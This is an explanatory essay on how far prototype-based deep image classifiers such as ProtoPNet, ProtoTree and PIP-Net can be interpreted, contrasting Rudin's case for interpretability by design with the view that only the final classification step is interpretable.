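# How far prototype-based deep networks can be interpreted

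## How a deep prototype network classifies

A deep prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with examples, or parts of examples, that it learned during training. Given a photograph of a bird, it might return "red-bellied woodpecker" and, as its explanation, two pairs of pictures: the head in the photograph beside the head of a woodpecker from the training set, and the wing beside another wing. Researchers disagree about how much of the network a person can understand from these pairs, and much of the disagreement is about details of the computation that produces them.

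Most of this research concerns images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, collected 53 papers from leading venues, 42 of them about images. The usual test is CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Some species, such as the fish crow and the common raven, look alike except for details like the beak, so comparing parts is a natural approach.

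### Prototypes without a neural network

Classifying by comparison is older than deep learning. The crudest way is to store every training case and give a new case the label of its nearest neighbour. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an overview of the field, notes that this method needs many distance computations and that the nearest neighbour may represent its class poorly. A shallow prototype model stores only a few typical cases per class, called prototypes, and compares new cases with those.

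The best-known model of this kind is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen invented. It starts with one or more prototypes for each class. For each training case, the algorithm finds the closest prototype and moves it a little towards the case if the two belong to the same class and a little away if they don't. Moving prototypes away from cases of other classes helps LVQ capture the boundary between classes. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) compared LVQ on simulated data with K-medoids, which picks central cases from each class without using the other classes. LVQ captured the shape of the boundary, while K-medoids produced an erratic one.

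*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why people can interpret such models. First, the prototypes lie in the input space or map easily onto it, so if the inputs are images, people can view each prototype as an image. Second, the distance between an input and a prototype has a simple formula, such as the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Third, the decision rule is simple, since the model gives each input the class of its nearest prototype. Showing that prototype and its distance from the input explains the decision. As an application, the paper cites a 2020 clinical study of adrenal masses that used urine steroid measurements.

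One problem with shallow models on complex data is their size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so even one prototype for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, takes about 150 million parameters. ResNet50, a standard deep network for the same task, has 26 million.

The other problem is accuracy, because a distance simple enough to interpret is also crude. If a bird moves ten pixels to the left in a photograph, nearly every pixel may change even though the species is the same. Even on small images of handwritten digits, a modern version of LVQ with two prototypes per digit reached only 80.5% accuracy in experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, while deep networks make almost no mistakes on such images.

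Researchers therefore put a deep network, called the backbone, before the prototype comparison. The backbone turns the image into internal features, and the model compares them with the prototypes in the space of those features, called the latent space. A classification head then turns the similarities into a score for each class. Saralajew and colleagues trace this arrangement to LeNet5, a 1998 digit-recognition network whose last layer measured how close an input was to a stored model of each class.

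### One image through ProtoPNet

Most later work builds on ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with prototypes, so the head of a bird can match one prototype and its wing another. An earlier design by some of the same researchers compared whole images with whole prototypes.

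The network receives a photograph from CUB, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Its backbone consists of the convolutional layers (which pass small learned filters over the picture) of a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, with two further layers on top. The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 vectors is called a latent patch and contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The grid preserves the layout of the photograph, so the vector in the upper right corresponds to the upper right of the picture.

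Each prototype is a vector of 128 numbers, the same length as a latent patch. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. The prototype layer computes the squared distance d² between every latent patch and every prototype by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. This produces 98,000 distances for one photograph.

Next, the layer inverts each distance into a similarity:

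similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains, it prevents a division by zero when patch and prototype coincide. With ε = 0.0001 and the natural logarithm, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
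| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score changes quickly when d² is near zero and very little when d² is large. Shrinking d² from 10 to 1 adds about 0.6 to the score, and shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) makes the reason easier to see by rewriting the similarity, for small ε, as approximately log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)). The value of ε also sets the maximum score. That paper uses one millionth, and under the same formula a perfect match would then score 13.8 instead of 9.2, so a raw score means little to someone who doesn't know ε.

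Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per position. ProtoPNet stretches them to the size of the photograph and displays them as a heat map that shows where the match lies. To classify the photograph, the network keeps only the largest of the 49, called the prototype's activation. It measures how strongly the best-matching patch resembles the prototype, wherever that patch is in the photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow activates a prototype for that species' head at 3.954 and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow at 1.447. If ε were 0.0001, these scores would correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

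The classification head is a table of weights, one for each combination of prototype and class. To score a class, the network multiplies each prototype's activation by its weight for that class and adds the results. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and at −0.5 for every other class. In the woodpecker example, the head prototype has an activation of 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. With a weight of 1 each, they add 10.891 to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The network predicts the class with the highest score. All 2,000 prototypes can contribute to this prediction in ProtoPNet, whereas LVQ uses only the nearest one.

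*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) describes classification as a chain of functions, argmax ∘ h ∘ a ∘ f, read from right to left. The backbone f maps the image to latent patches, a computes the activations, h computes the class scores, and argmax picks the class with the highest score.

### Training and prototype projection

ProtoPNet learns which parts of a bird to use from photographs labeled with species names but not with parts such as heads or wings. Training runs in three stages that can repeat.

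In the first stage, gradient descent (which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce an error) changes the backbone and the prototypes together while the head stays fixed. The error has three terms. The first penalises wrong classifications. The second, the cluster term, pulls at least one latent patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class. The third, the separation term, pushes the patches of each image away from the prototypes of other classes. The fixed weights of −0.5 also encourage separation, because a patch from a crow that lies too close to a raven prototype lowers the score for "crow" and increases the error.

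After this stage, each prototype is a point in the latent space that may not correspond to any photograph. It may lie somewhere between the patches of several training images. The backbone computes features from pixels but cannot convert features back into pixels, so it cannot produce a picture of such a point. The earlier whole-image design used a decoder, a second network that draws a picture from a latent vector, but Chen and colleagues report that it failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. Displaying the nearest training patch would show the user something different from what the network compares with the input.

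Prototype projection, the second stage, removes that discrepancy. It replaces each prototype with the closest latent patch from the training images of the prototype's class. The training photograph that supplied the patch then matches the prototype at d² = 0, which gives the highest possible similarity score. To show the prototype as a picture, ProtoPNet runs that photograph through the network, enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the photograph's size, and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the map's values. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), who criticize the network's explanations in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call projection crucial to the claim that the network is interpretable.

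Overwriting the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if, roughly, the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be about 14 points or more by their formula, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together. The theorem describes a worst case, so many predictions with a smaller lead may also stay the same, but it does not guarantee this.

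The third stage adjusts only the final layer. The weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to start at −0.5, and a penalty pushes them towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a crow because it doesn't look like a raven". Some negative weights can remain under the original training procedure, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the final layer's weights as constrained to be positive.

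Later designs keep the order of backbone, prototypes and head but replace nearly every part. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that measure the angle between two vectors instead of their distance, and others that represent a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a point. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues) reports that using the angle in the original ProtoPNet made the network much less sensitive to training settings. Some recent networks, including PIP-Net, omit projection, so their prototypes no longer coincide with particular training patches.

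### What "interpretable" means

There are two general ways to make a model's decisions understandable. Post-hoc methods use a separate procedure after training to produce an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the output. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, describes this as a choice made at the level of the learning algorithm.

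A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because it approximates the model's behaviour from outside. Chen and colleagues do not count ProtoPNet's explanations as post-hoc, because the similarities it displays are, by construction, the numbers that the head adds up. Whether a person who sees those numbers and pictures understands the decision is a separate question, and the answer depends on the definition of "interpretable".

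Interpretability has no generally accepted definition. In another chapter, *Interpretability*, Molnar acknowledges that the term is hard to define mathematically and offers two informal definitions: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Saralajew and colleagues follow Molnar and call a model interpretable if people can understand its behaviour and predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues start from the descriptions a system gives, which must be simple enough for a person to understand and use vocabulary that is meaningful to the user. They add their own requirement that the description match the model's internal reasoning, because a clear description has no value if it describes something the model did not do.

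LVQ on images meets both standards fairly clearly, as long as there are few prototypes. For ProtoPNet, the two standards apply to different things. The definition that Saralajew and colleagues use covers every step from the pixels to the class score, including the backbone with its millions of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues apply theirs to the pair of pictures. A birdwatcher can compare two heads at a glance, and heads and wings are part of a birdwatcher's vocabulary. But the network compared two lists of 128 or more numbers, and the pictures accurately describe that comparison only if the numbers were close for the reasons a person would find in the pictures.

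## The case that these networks are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, made the best-known argument for networks of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She first objects to post-hoc explanations, which usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the two must disagree somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither model.

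Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used race. Maps that highlight important pixels do not show how the network used those pixels. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same pixels in a photograph of a dog.

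ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the similarity scores that its final layer adds up to make that prediction, so it needs no second model to explain it. Rudin therefore calls its explanations "the actual computations of the model".

Rudin thinks each field needs its own definition of interpretability and does not offer a general one. For images, the proposed standard is how experts explain a classification to each other, by pointing to parts of the picture and explaining why those parts matter. A network that highlights a bird's head and shows a similar head from its training set meets this standard. The standard applies to the form of the explanation and does not require anyone to follow what the backbone does with the pixels.

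Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable has to make it less accurate. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and researchers call this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that people can understand. This makes accurate, interpretable models plausible, but it takes experiments to show that a particular design is one of them.

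### From drawn digits to photographed parts

Rudin also co-authored *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which tested the earlier whole-image design on handwritten digits. The network's encoder compresses each picture to 40 numbers. The 15 prototypes are points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder can draw them as pictures.

Two terms in the training error keep the decoded prototypes meaningful. The first pulls each prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and the second pulls each encoded training image towards at least one prototype. When the researchers trained a network on pictures of cars without either term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

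A reader can check this network's predictions against a short list of distances. One test image of a 6 was 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the three prototypes that look like a 6, and at least 0.70 from the other twelve. The reader needs the weights as well as the drawings, because one prototype looks like a 2 but the head gives it larger weights for 7, 8 and 9 than for 2.

The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. In recognising the viewing angle of car pictures, it reached 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154. Li and colleagues claim only that the design lets people "partially trace" how the network classified an image.

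ProtoPNet replaced the decoder's drawings with crops from real photographs, which depend on prototype projection. The theorem Chen and colleagues prove about this step limits how far a prototype may move, relative to its distance from the image's nearest latent patch. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets the limit. At δ = 0.5, the limit is 22% of that distance for a prototype of the correct class, which must also have started within 0.71 of the patch, and slightly less than 18% for a prototype of another class. In both cases, the patch must remain the nearest one after the move.

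Under these conditions, and with ten prototypes per class, projection can shrink the correct class's lead by at most 16.2 points, so a lead of at least that size guarantees that the prediction stays the same. The proof assumes that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, which real networks only approximate. The limits on how far a prototype can move are also strictest where the explanation is most convincing, because a prototype that almost coincides with a patch can hardly move.

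Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks that had the same backbone and the same training photographs. These are the accuracies, in percent, on CUB photographs cropped to the bird:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

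ProtoPNet was more accurate than the plain network with the two VGG backbones and up to 3.5 points less accurate with the other four. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. The sum has the same form as a single network's score, but a reader checking it has three times as many prototypes to go through.

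### Shorter explanations

Even a single ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for a reader to examine. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, instead arranged prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each branching point. Their network, ProtoTree, classifies an image with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye, for example, as a scarlet tanager. Unlike a list of similarities, the path through the tree includes absent parts as explicit steps.

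During training, each image takes both branches at once. The share that goes to the "present" side is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the prototype and the nearest latent patch. It is 1 for a perfect match and one half at a distance of about 0.69. After training, the tree can send each image down a single path, choosing "present" whenever the share exceeds one half. Following a single path gave the same prediction as following both branches for 98.7% of the test images.

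A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed branches whose endpoints hardly favoured any species. This left about 202 prototypes, and a prediction took about eight decisions on average. Projection moved the prototypes by an average distance of only 0.002, and accuracy on CUB stayed at 82.2%.

The same paper lists 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but some of the difference may come from the backbone. ProtoTree's backbone was larger and had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals. On Stanford Cars, the tree reached 86.6%, against 86.1% for ProtoPNet. Five trees together reached 87.2% on CUB, but a reader would have to follow up to 45 decisions.

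Short explanations can still have confusing prototypes. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of two children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog in the scene. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree learn from class labels, and training on the label "happy" does not require them to distinguish suns from dogs. A single prototype could represent both, which would classify the pictures correctly but make little sense to a person.

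PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. Each output channel of its backbone acts as one prototype. At every position in the image, a softmax (a function that converts numbers into positive shares that sum to 1) divides the patch among the prototypes. In pretraining, the network receives two versions of the same photograph, altered mildly enough that people would still consider them similar. For each position, the training error is the negative logarithm of the dot product of the two lists of shares. With two prototypes, if the patch gets shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions, the dot product is 0.82 and the error is 0.20. If the shares are reversed in the second version, the dot product is 0.18 and the error is 1.71. The error reaches zero only if the softmax assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both versions.

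The network could satisfy this term by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. A second term prevents that by rewarding the network for using every prototype at least once in each batch of images.

A prototype's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the image. The head then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, as ProtoPNet's does. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class, though some count much more than others. During training, the head passes each class score s through log(s² + 1), which helps push unnecessary weights towards zero. More than 99% of the head's weights end up at zero.

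With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB. It used 495 prototypes in all and about ten for a single photograph. Only four of those ten counted towards the predicted species. It reached 88.2% on Stanford Cars and 92.0% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

The scoring sheet also lets the network abstain, because an image with none of the known parts scores close to zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues set thresholds at which the cat-and-dog network accepted 95% of pet photographs. At those thresholds, it accepted only 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs.

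On a more varied set of 158 ImageNet categories, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy and a plain ConvNeXt reached 91%. The researchers had not tuned PIP-Net for accuracy on this set, so the six-point gap may overstate how much accuracy the design loses.

### Accuracy in 2026

Newer networks have narrowed the accuracy gap on birds. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained backbone, fits a list of typical latent vectors to its output, about ten for each class, and then trains a non-negative head on top. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant reached 87.9% on CUB in a robustness test. A separate accuracy comparison in the paper lists 88.4% for the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny and 84.3% for PIP-Net. The two tests may have used different settings, so the half-point gap between ProtoQuant and the plain network is approximate. With the older ResNet-50, ProtoQuant reached 82.5% and the plain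 network 84.5%.

*DisParQ* (2026) reproduced ProtoQuant's accuracy with a different backbone, a small vision transformer, getting 87.0% compared with the original paper's 86.9%. It also points out that ProtoQuant's backbone had been trained on the bird photographs before it was frozen. In its own experiments, such training improved ProtoQuant's accuracy but made the prototypes correspond less well to parts of the object. If this holds more widely, training that helps a prototype network match a plain one in accuracy can also make it harder to interpret, and a table of accuracies would not show this.

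Some researchers report no performance gap between their prototype-based networks and plain ones. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report that their network consistently outperforms plain networks with the same backbones across five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. OPAL's prototypes are fixed directions in the latent space, which the researchers choose before training. Unlike explanations of the form "this looks like that", OPAL's show the user regions of the input image without a training example for comparison.

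*Diverse by Design* (2026) keeps ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per species and reports 81.6% accuracy with a DenseNet-161 backbone. Evidence from fine-grained datasets like these supports Rudin's claim that a prototype layer need not reduce accuracy much.

### Correcting a network by editing its head

Rudin also makes a practical case for interpretable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when the researchers could interpret the results, find faults in the data and fix them. A user of a deep prototype network might also notice a fault, such as a prototype that shows a patch of background. But retraining the network without that prototype can take days, and the prototype may come back in another form.

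Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by computing many good heads in advance. They call the method Proto-RSet. It keeps the backbone and the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet fixed, so each training image becomes a list of activations. Finding the head's weights is then an ordinary logistic regression, and its error surface is a bowl. Let w* be the weights at the bottom of the bowl, ℓ(w*) their error, and θ the largest error the researchers will accept, which was 10% above the minimum in most experiments. Near the bottom, a quadratic formula approximates the bowl, and the acceptable weights w are those that satisfy

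(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ(w*))

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the error rises as the weights change. The solutions fill an ellipsoid around w*. To keep H small, Proto-RSet lets each prototype count only towards its own class. For a network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, this reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000 and the number of entries in H from 160 billion to 4 million.

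Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. Geometrically, this cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. The cross-section is a smaller ellipsoid, which the user can cut again to remove further prototypes. The remaining weights adjust to compensate. When the researchers removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no acceptable head gives the prototype zero weight, and the software warns the user.

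Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with six backbones each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in every case, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy held up as they removed up to 100 prototypes at random.

They then tested the method with people. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to use the squares. Participants recruited online had to find and remove the prototypes that showed squares. The analysis covers 31 participants. The researchers rejected another 20 submissions because those participants found too few of the faulty prototypes or removed too many sound ones, so the results come only from people who had understood the task.

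On average, these participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, and computation took about two of those minutes. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, needed 94 minutes of computation for the same requests. Retraining the head took 8.4 minutes and gave about the same accuracy as Proto-RSet, but it did not guarantee that the unwanted weights stayed at zero. Proto-RSet's edits removed bad reasons from the explanations but did not make the network better at recognising birds. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average on the photographs used to check it, which had no squares.

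A second test used photographs of skin lesions. Ten of the network's 21 prototypes either showed something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, Proto-RSet gave a warning that no acceptable head could omit it. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present this as a useful warning against an unreasonable edit. It may also mean that the network depended on something a doctor would not accept as evidence, because the prototype had looked like one of the faulty ones. The researchers later added 25 random training patches as candidate prototypes and could then remove all ten without losing accuracy.

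All of these edits change the head but not the backbone, so a backbone that has learned to respond to coloured squares still responds to them afterwards. The user can remove a prototype only if the squares are visible in it and the user notices them. One participant found all 27 prototypes that the researchers considered clearly faulty, but seven others that focused on squares remained in the network.

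### What the case assumes

Coloured squares are easy to recognise, so participants could see at once what those prototypes had in common with the photographs. Most prototypes show something less obvious, such as part of a wing, and the user has to work out how it resembles the image. The case for interpretability by design assumes that the user can do this, because it assumes that things that match closely in the latent space also look alike to a person.

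Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They looked up the patches closest to several prototypes and found, for one of them, only heads of black-footed albatrosses and, for another, only yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They say that this is generally true of their prototypes. Nauta and colleagues are more cautious in the ProtoTree paper. They found that it was not always clear why the network had rated an image as highly similar to a prototype. PIP-Net's pretraining is meant to bring the two kinds of similarity together, which suggests that they do not always agree.

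Nothing in the design guarantees that the network's basis for a match is the one a user would infer. If a wing patch matches a prototype because the lighting is similar in both photographs, a user who sees two wings will probably assume the patches matched because both show wings.

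## The case that only the final step is interpretable

A person may be able to follow how much a match between two wing patches counted towards the prediction, even if nobody can tell why the patches matched. Saralajew and colleagues consider it misleading to call a deep prototype network interpretable, because most classification heads can give a weak match more influence than a strong one, and the distances the head uses come from a backbone that nobody can explain. They write that such a network is at best "partially interpretable", because it gives some insight into the final classification step.

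### Heads as radial basis function networks

The first reason comes from comparing the head with the radial basis function (RBF) network, a model from 1988. An RBF network stores points called centres. It measures the distance r from an input to each centre and converts each distance into a similarity with a fixed formula. A common choice is the Gaussian, exp(−r²/σ), which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further away, at a rate that depends on σ. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

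The head of ProtoPNet is an RBF network with prototypes as centres and latent patches as inputs, except that it uses a logarithm in place of the Gaussian. Saralajew and colleagues compared 13 earlier architectures and found that almost all have such a head, with some constraint or penalty on the weights. PIP-Net uses dot products instead of distances, so its head is not strictly an RBF network, but it computes the same kind of weighted sum.

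Many prototype networks are good at rejecting unfamiliar images, partly because an input far from every centre gets about the same score for every class.

Prototype heads that work as RBF networks are harder to interpret than LVQ, which gives an input the class of its nearest prototype. In an RBF network, the predicted class also depends on the weights. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a crow prototype with a weight of 5, and 0.5 to a raven prototype with a weight of 14. "Crow" gets 4.5 points and "raven" gets 7, so the network predicts "raven" although the photograph is more similar to the crow prototype. And since nothing limits the weights, a reader can't tell whether 7 points is a high score.

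By contrast, *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes RBF networks as highly explainable compared with regular neural networks. Both assessments can be right, because a distance to a stored point is easier to understand than the output of an ordinary hidden layer, but a weighted sum of such distances is harder to understand than LVQ's rule.

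Saralajew and colleagues seem to apply their own standard loosely, though. They object that the most similar prototype need not determine the class, yet they accept heads that average the similarities, as the network LucidPPN does. Averaging does not follow the nearest-prototype rule either. A class with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5 and loses to a class with 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging does ensure that equal similarities count equally, and this may be the more defensible requirement.

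### Uneven weights in PIP-Net

The design of a head determines how badly it violates that requirement. ProtoPNet starts every prototype's weight for its own class at 1, whereas PIP-Net allows any non-negative weight. Saralajew and colleagues report that a PIP-Net trained on CUB had an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a blue jay prototype with a similarity of 0.6 adds 8.5 points to its class, while a green jay prototype with a similarity of 0.95 adds only 8.3.

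The averages show that similarities to prototypes of different species cannot be compared directly. They do not prove on their own that the network favours blue jays, because a class with three relevant prototypes needs larger weights than a class with five to reach the same total.

More direct evidence comes from a photograph of a fish crow that PIP-Net misclassified as a common raven. Ravens have curved, hook-like beaks and regions of larger feathers, while crows have streamlined beaks and small feathers. The prototype most similar to the photograph showed feathers and correctly indicated a crow. A prototype of a hook-like beak was less similar but had a larger weight, which shifted the prediction towards "raven". The researchers selected this single example, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

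Preventing a network from choosing large weights lowers its accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of PIP-Net in which the weights for each class had to be positive and add up to 1. Its accuracy on CUB was 28.6%, against 84.3% for the original. The drop was smaller for RBF networks with 20 centres and no backbone, where the same constraint reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.2% to 77.3%. Uneven weights therefore seem to account for much of the accuracy of these heads, at least when the head can count only evidence in favour of a class. The researchers' own solution also counts the absence of a component as evidence.

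### Reading the contributions instead

A defender of PIP-Net can reply that the similarities were meant to be read together with the weights. Nauta and colleagues present the network as a scoring sheet, and items on a scoring sheet can be worth different numbers of points. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on classifying chest X-rays, reads PIP-Net's explanations this way, treating a prototype as support for a class when its weight times its similarity is large.

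This reply preserves much of the claim to interpretability, because the products are exact and add up to the class score. In the invented example, a reader who sees 4.5 points for "crow" and 7 for "raven" knows why the network predicted "raven". Saralajew and colleagues diagnosed the real crow error in much the same way, by examining the similarities and weights together. Uneven weights can also be reasonable, because a hooked beak may be better evidence for a raven than a patch of feathers is for a crow, and a birdwatcher would also weigh them differently.

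But on this account, the explanation is no longer simply that the bird looks like a raven. The reader also needs a second number, the weight, which the pictures do not justify. The weight is 14 because that value reduced errors during training. The usual display may not show it, either. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), PIP-Net explains a prediction by marking the image regions that best match the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. Someone who sees only the marked regions can't tell how many points each one added.

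A prototype's contribution to one class is also hard to interpret on its own. If a prototype adds 7 points to "raven" and 7 to "crow", it has no effect on the choice between them, though it looks like strong evidence on the raven's sheet. Saralajew and colleagues found a related error in PIP-Net with scarlet and summer tanagers, which have similar head colours but different wings. The two species share a prototype, but PIP-Net gave it more weight for the scarlet tanager, and this led it to misclassify a photograph. The scarlet tanager's sheet would show a matching head, which doesn't distinguish the two species. A reader has to compare both species' sheets to notice the mistake.

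### What partial interpretability covers

The second reason for the label "partially interpretable" is that ProtoPNet compares features whose meaning nobody knows, however good the head is. In LVQ, a person can see which pixels differ between a prototype and an image. ProtoPNet's distance is just as easy to calculate, but a person can't tell from it why two patches are close.

A deep prototype network is partially interpretable if a person can follow how the head combines the activations but not how the backbone produced the features behind them. For the fish crow, a person can see that a feather prototype and a beak prototype counted, how many points each added, and for which species. The network does not show why this bird's beak matched a hook-like one. The backbone may have responded to the beak's outline, its colour, or the sky behind it.

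Saralajew and colleagues claim only that the final step is interpretable in their own network, whose head is designed to be read as probabilities. They could not explain why one component in an explanation was more important than another. When the rectangle around a match contained both bird and background, they were often unsure which the network had used. However, they call the version without a backbone inherently interpretable.

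Even partial interpretability requires a well-designed head. If the weights can't be compared across classes, a person can check the arithmetic and still misjudge which matches mattered.

The label "interpretable" also has to require more than a final weighted sum, because ordinary image classifiers usually end in one too. Anyone can list the features in that last layer and multiply them by their weights. A prototype network adds a picture to each term of the sum, so its advantage depends on how well the picture shows what the term measures. Two other approaches make this easier to examine because they apply prototypes only to the last stage and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

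### IDEAL

In *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) present IDEAL, a method that classifies images in two stages. First, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of general images extracts features. The second stage groups the training images by their features, picks a prototype for each group, and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. This is LVQ's decision rule applied to whole images, so the second stage has no weights to misread. The researchers state that they do not aim to explain the latent space.

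On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, IDEAL reached 95.6% accuracy using a vision transformer with no further training on those photographs. The same transformer reached 98.5% as an ordinary classifier after further training on them. The 95.6% result used prototypes that each average several images and cannot be displayed as photographs. Replacing each average with the nearest real image lowered accuracy to 94.0%. Letting the nine nearest prototypes vote raised it to 95.3%, but a reader then has to check nine comparisons.

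Angelov and colleagues also tried IDEAL on backbones that they had trained further on the target photographs. On CIFAR-10, this raised its accuracy to 98.5%, and prototypes chosen at random from the training images worked as well as carefully selected ones. Their explanation is that the extra training moves images of the same class close together in the latent space. This supports the second argument of Saralajew and colleagues. If almost any photograph of a ship can serve as the ship prototype, the backbone has already separated ships from everything else, and the photograph shown explains very little of how it did so.

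Leaving the backbone alone can also keep it from learning misleading cues. Angelov and colleagues tested IDEAL on five bird species from CUB, after adding coloured squares to the training photographs of three of them. They measured performance with the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases. With real images as prototypes, the vision transformer scored 82.9 if it had not trained on these photographs and 74.0 if it had. Without that training, the backbone could not learn that a blue square means "crested auklet". With two older backbones, however, further training gave better scores despite the squares, so the benefit depends on how good the backbone's general features are.

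A reader can learn little from a latent distance, as one example shows. IDEAL correctly classified a black-footed albatross whose nearest prototype was at a distance of 39.120. The second nearest, a sooty albatross, was at 39.138. The least similar prototype, a groove-billed ani (a black bird of the cuckoo family), was at 39.925, only 2% further away than the nearest. The decision rule is clear, but IDEAL chose between two species on a difference of 0.018, and nobody can say what that difference measures.

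### Splitting a trained head into parts

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, start from an ordinary classifier and change none of its predictions. In such a network, each class has a weight vector v. The network multiplies v with the feature vector at every position in the image and averages the results to get the class score. Tan and colleagues split v into a few vectors, typically three:

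v = p₁ + p₂ + p₃

Each of the three parts produces a heat map, and the averages of these maps add up exactly to the class score. For birds, the parts tend to correspond to the head, wing and belly.

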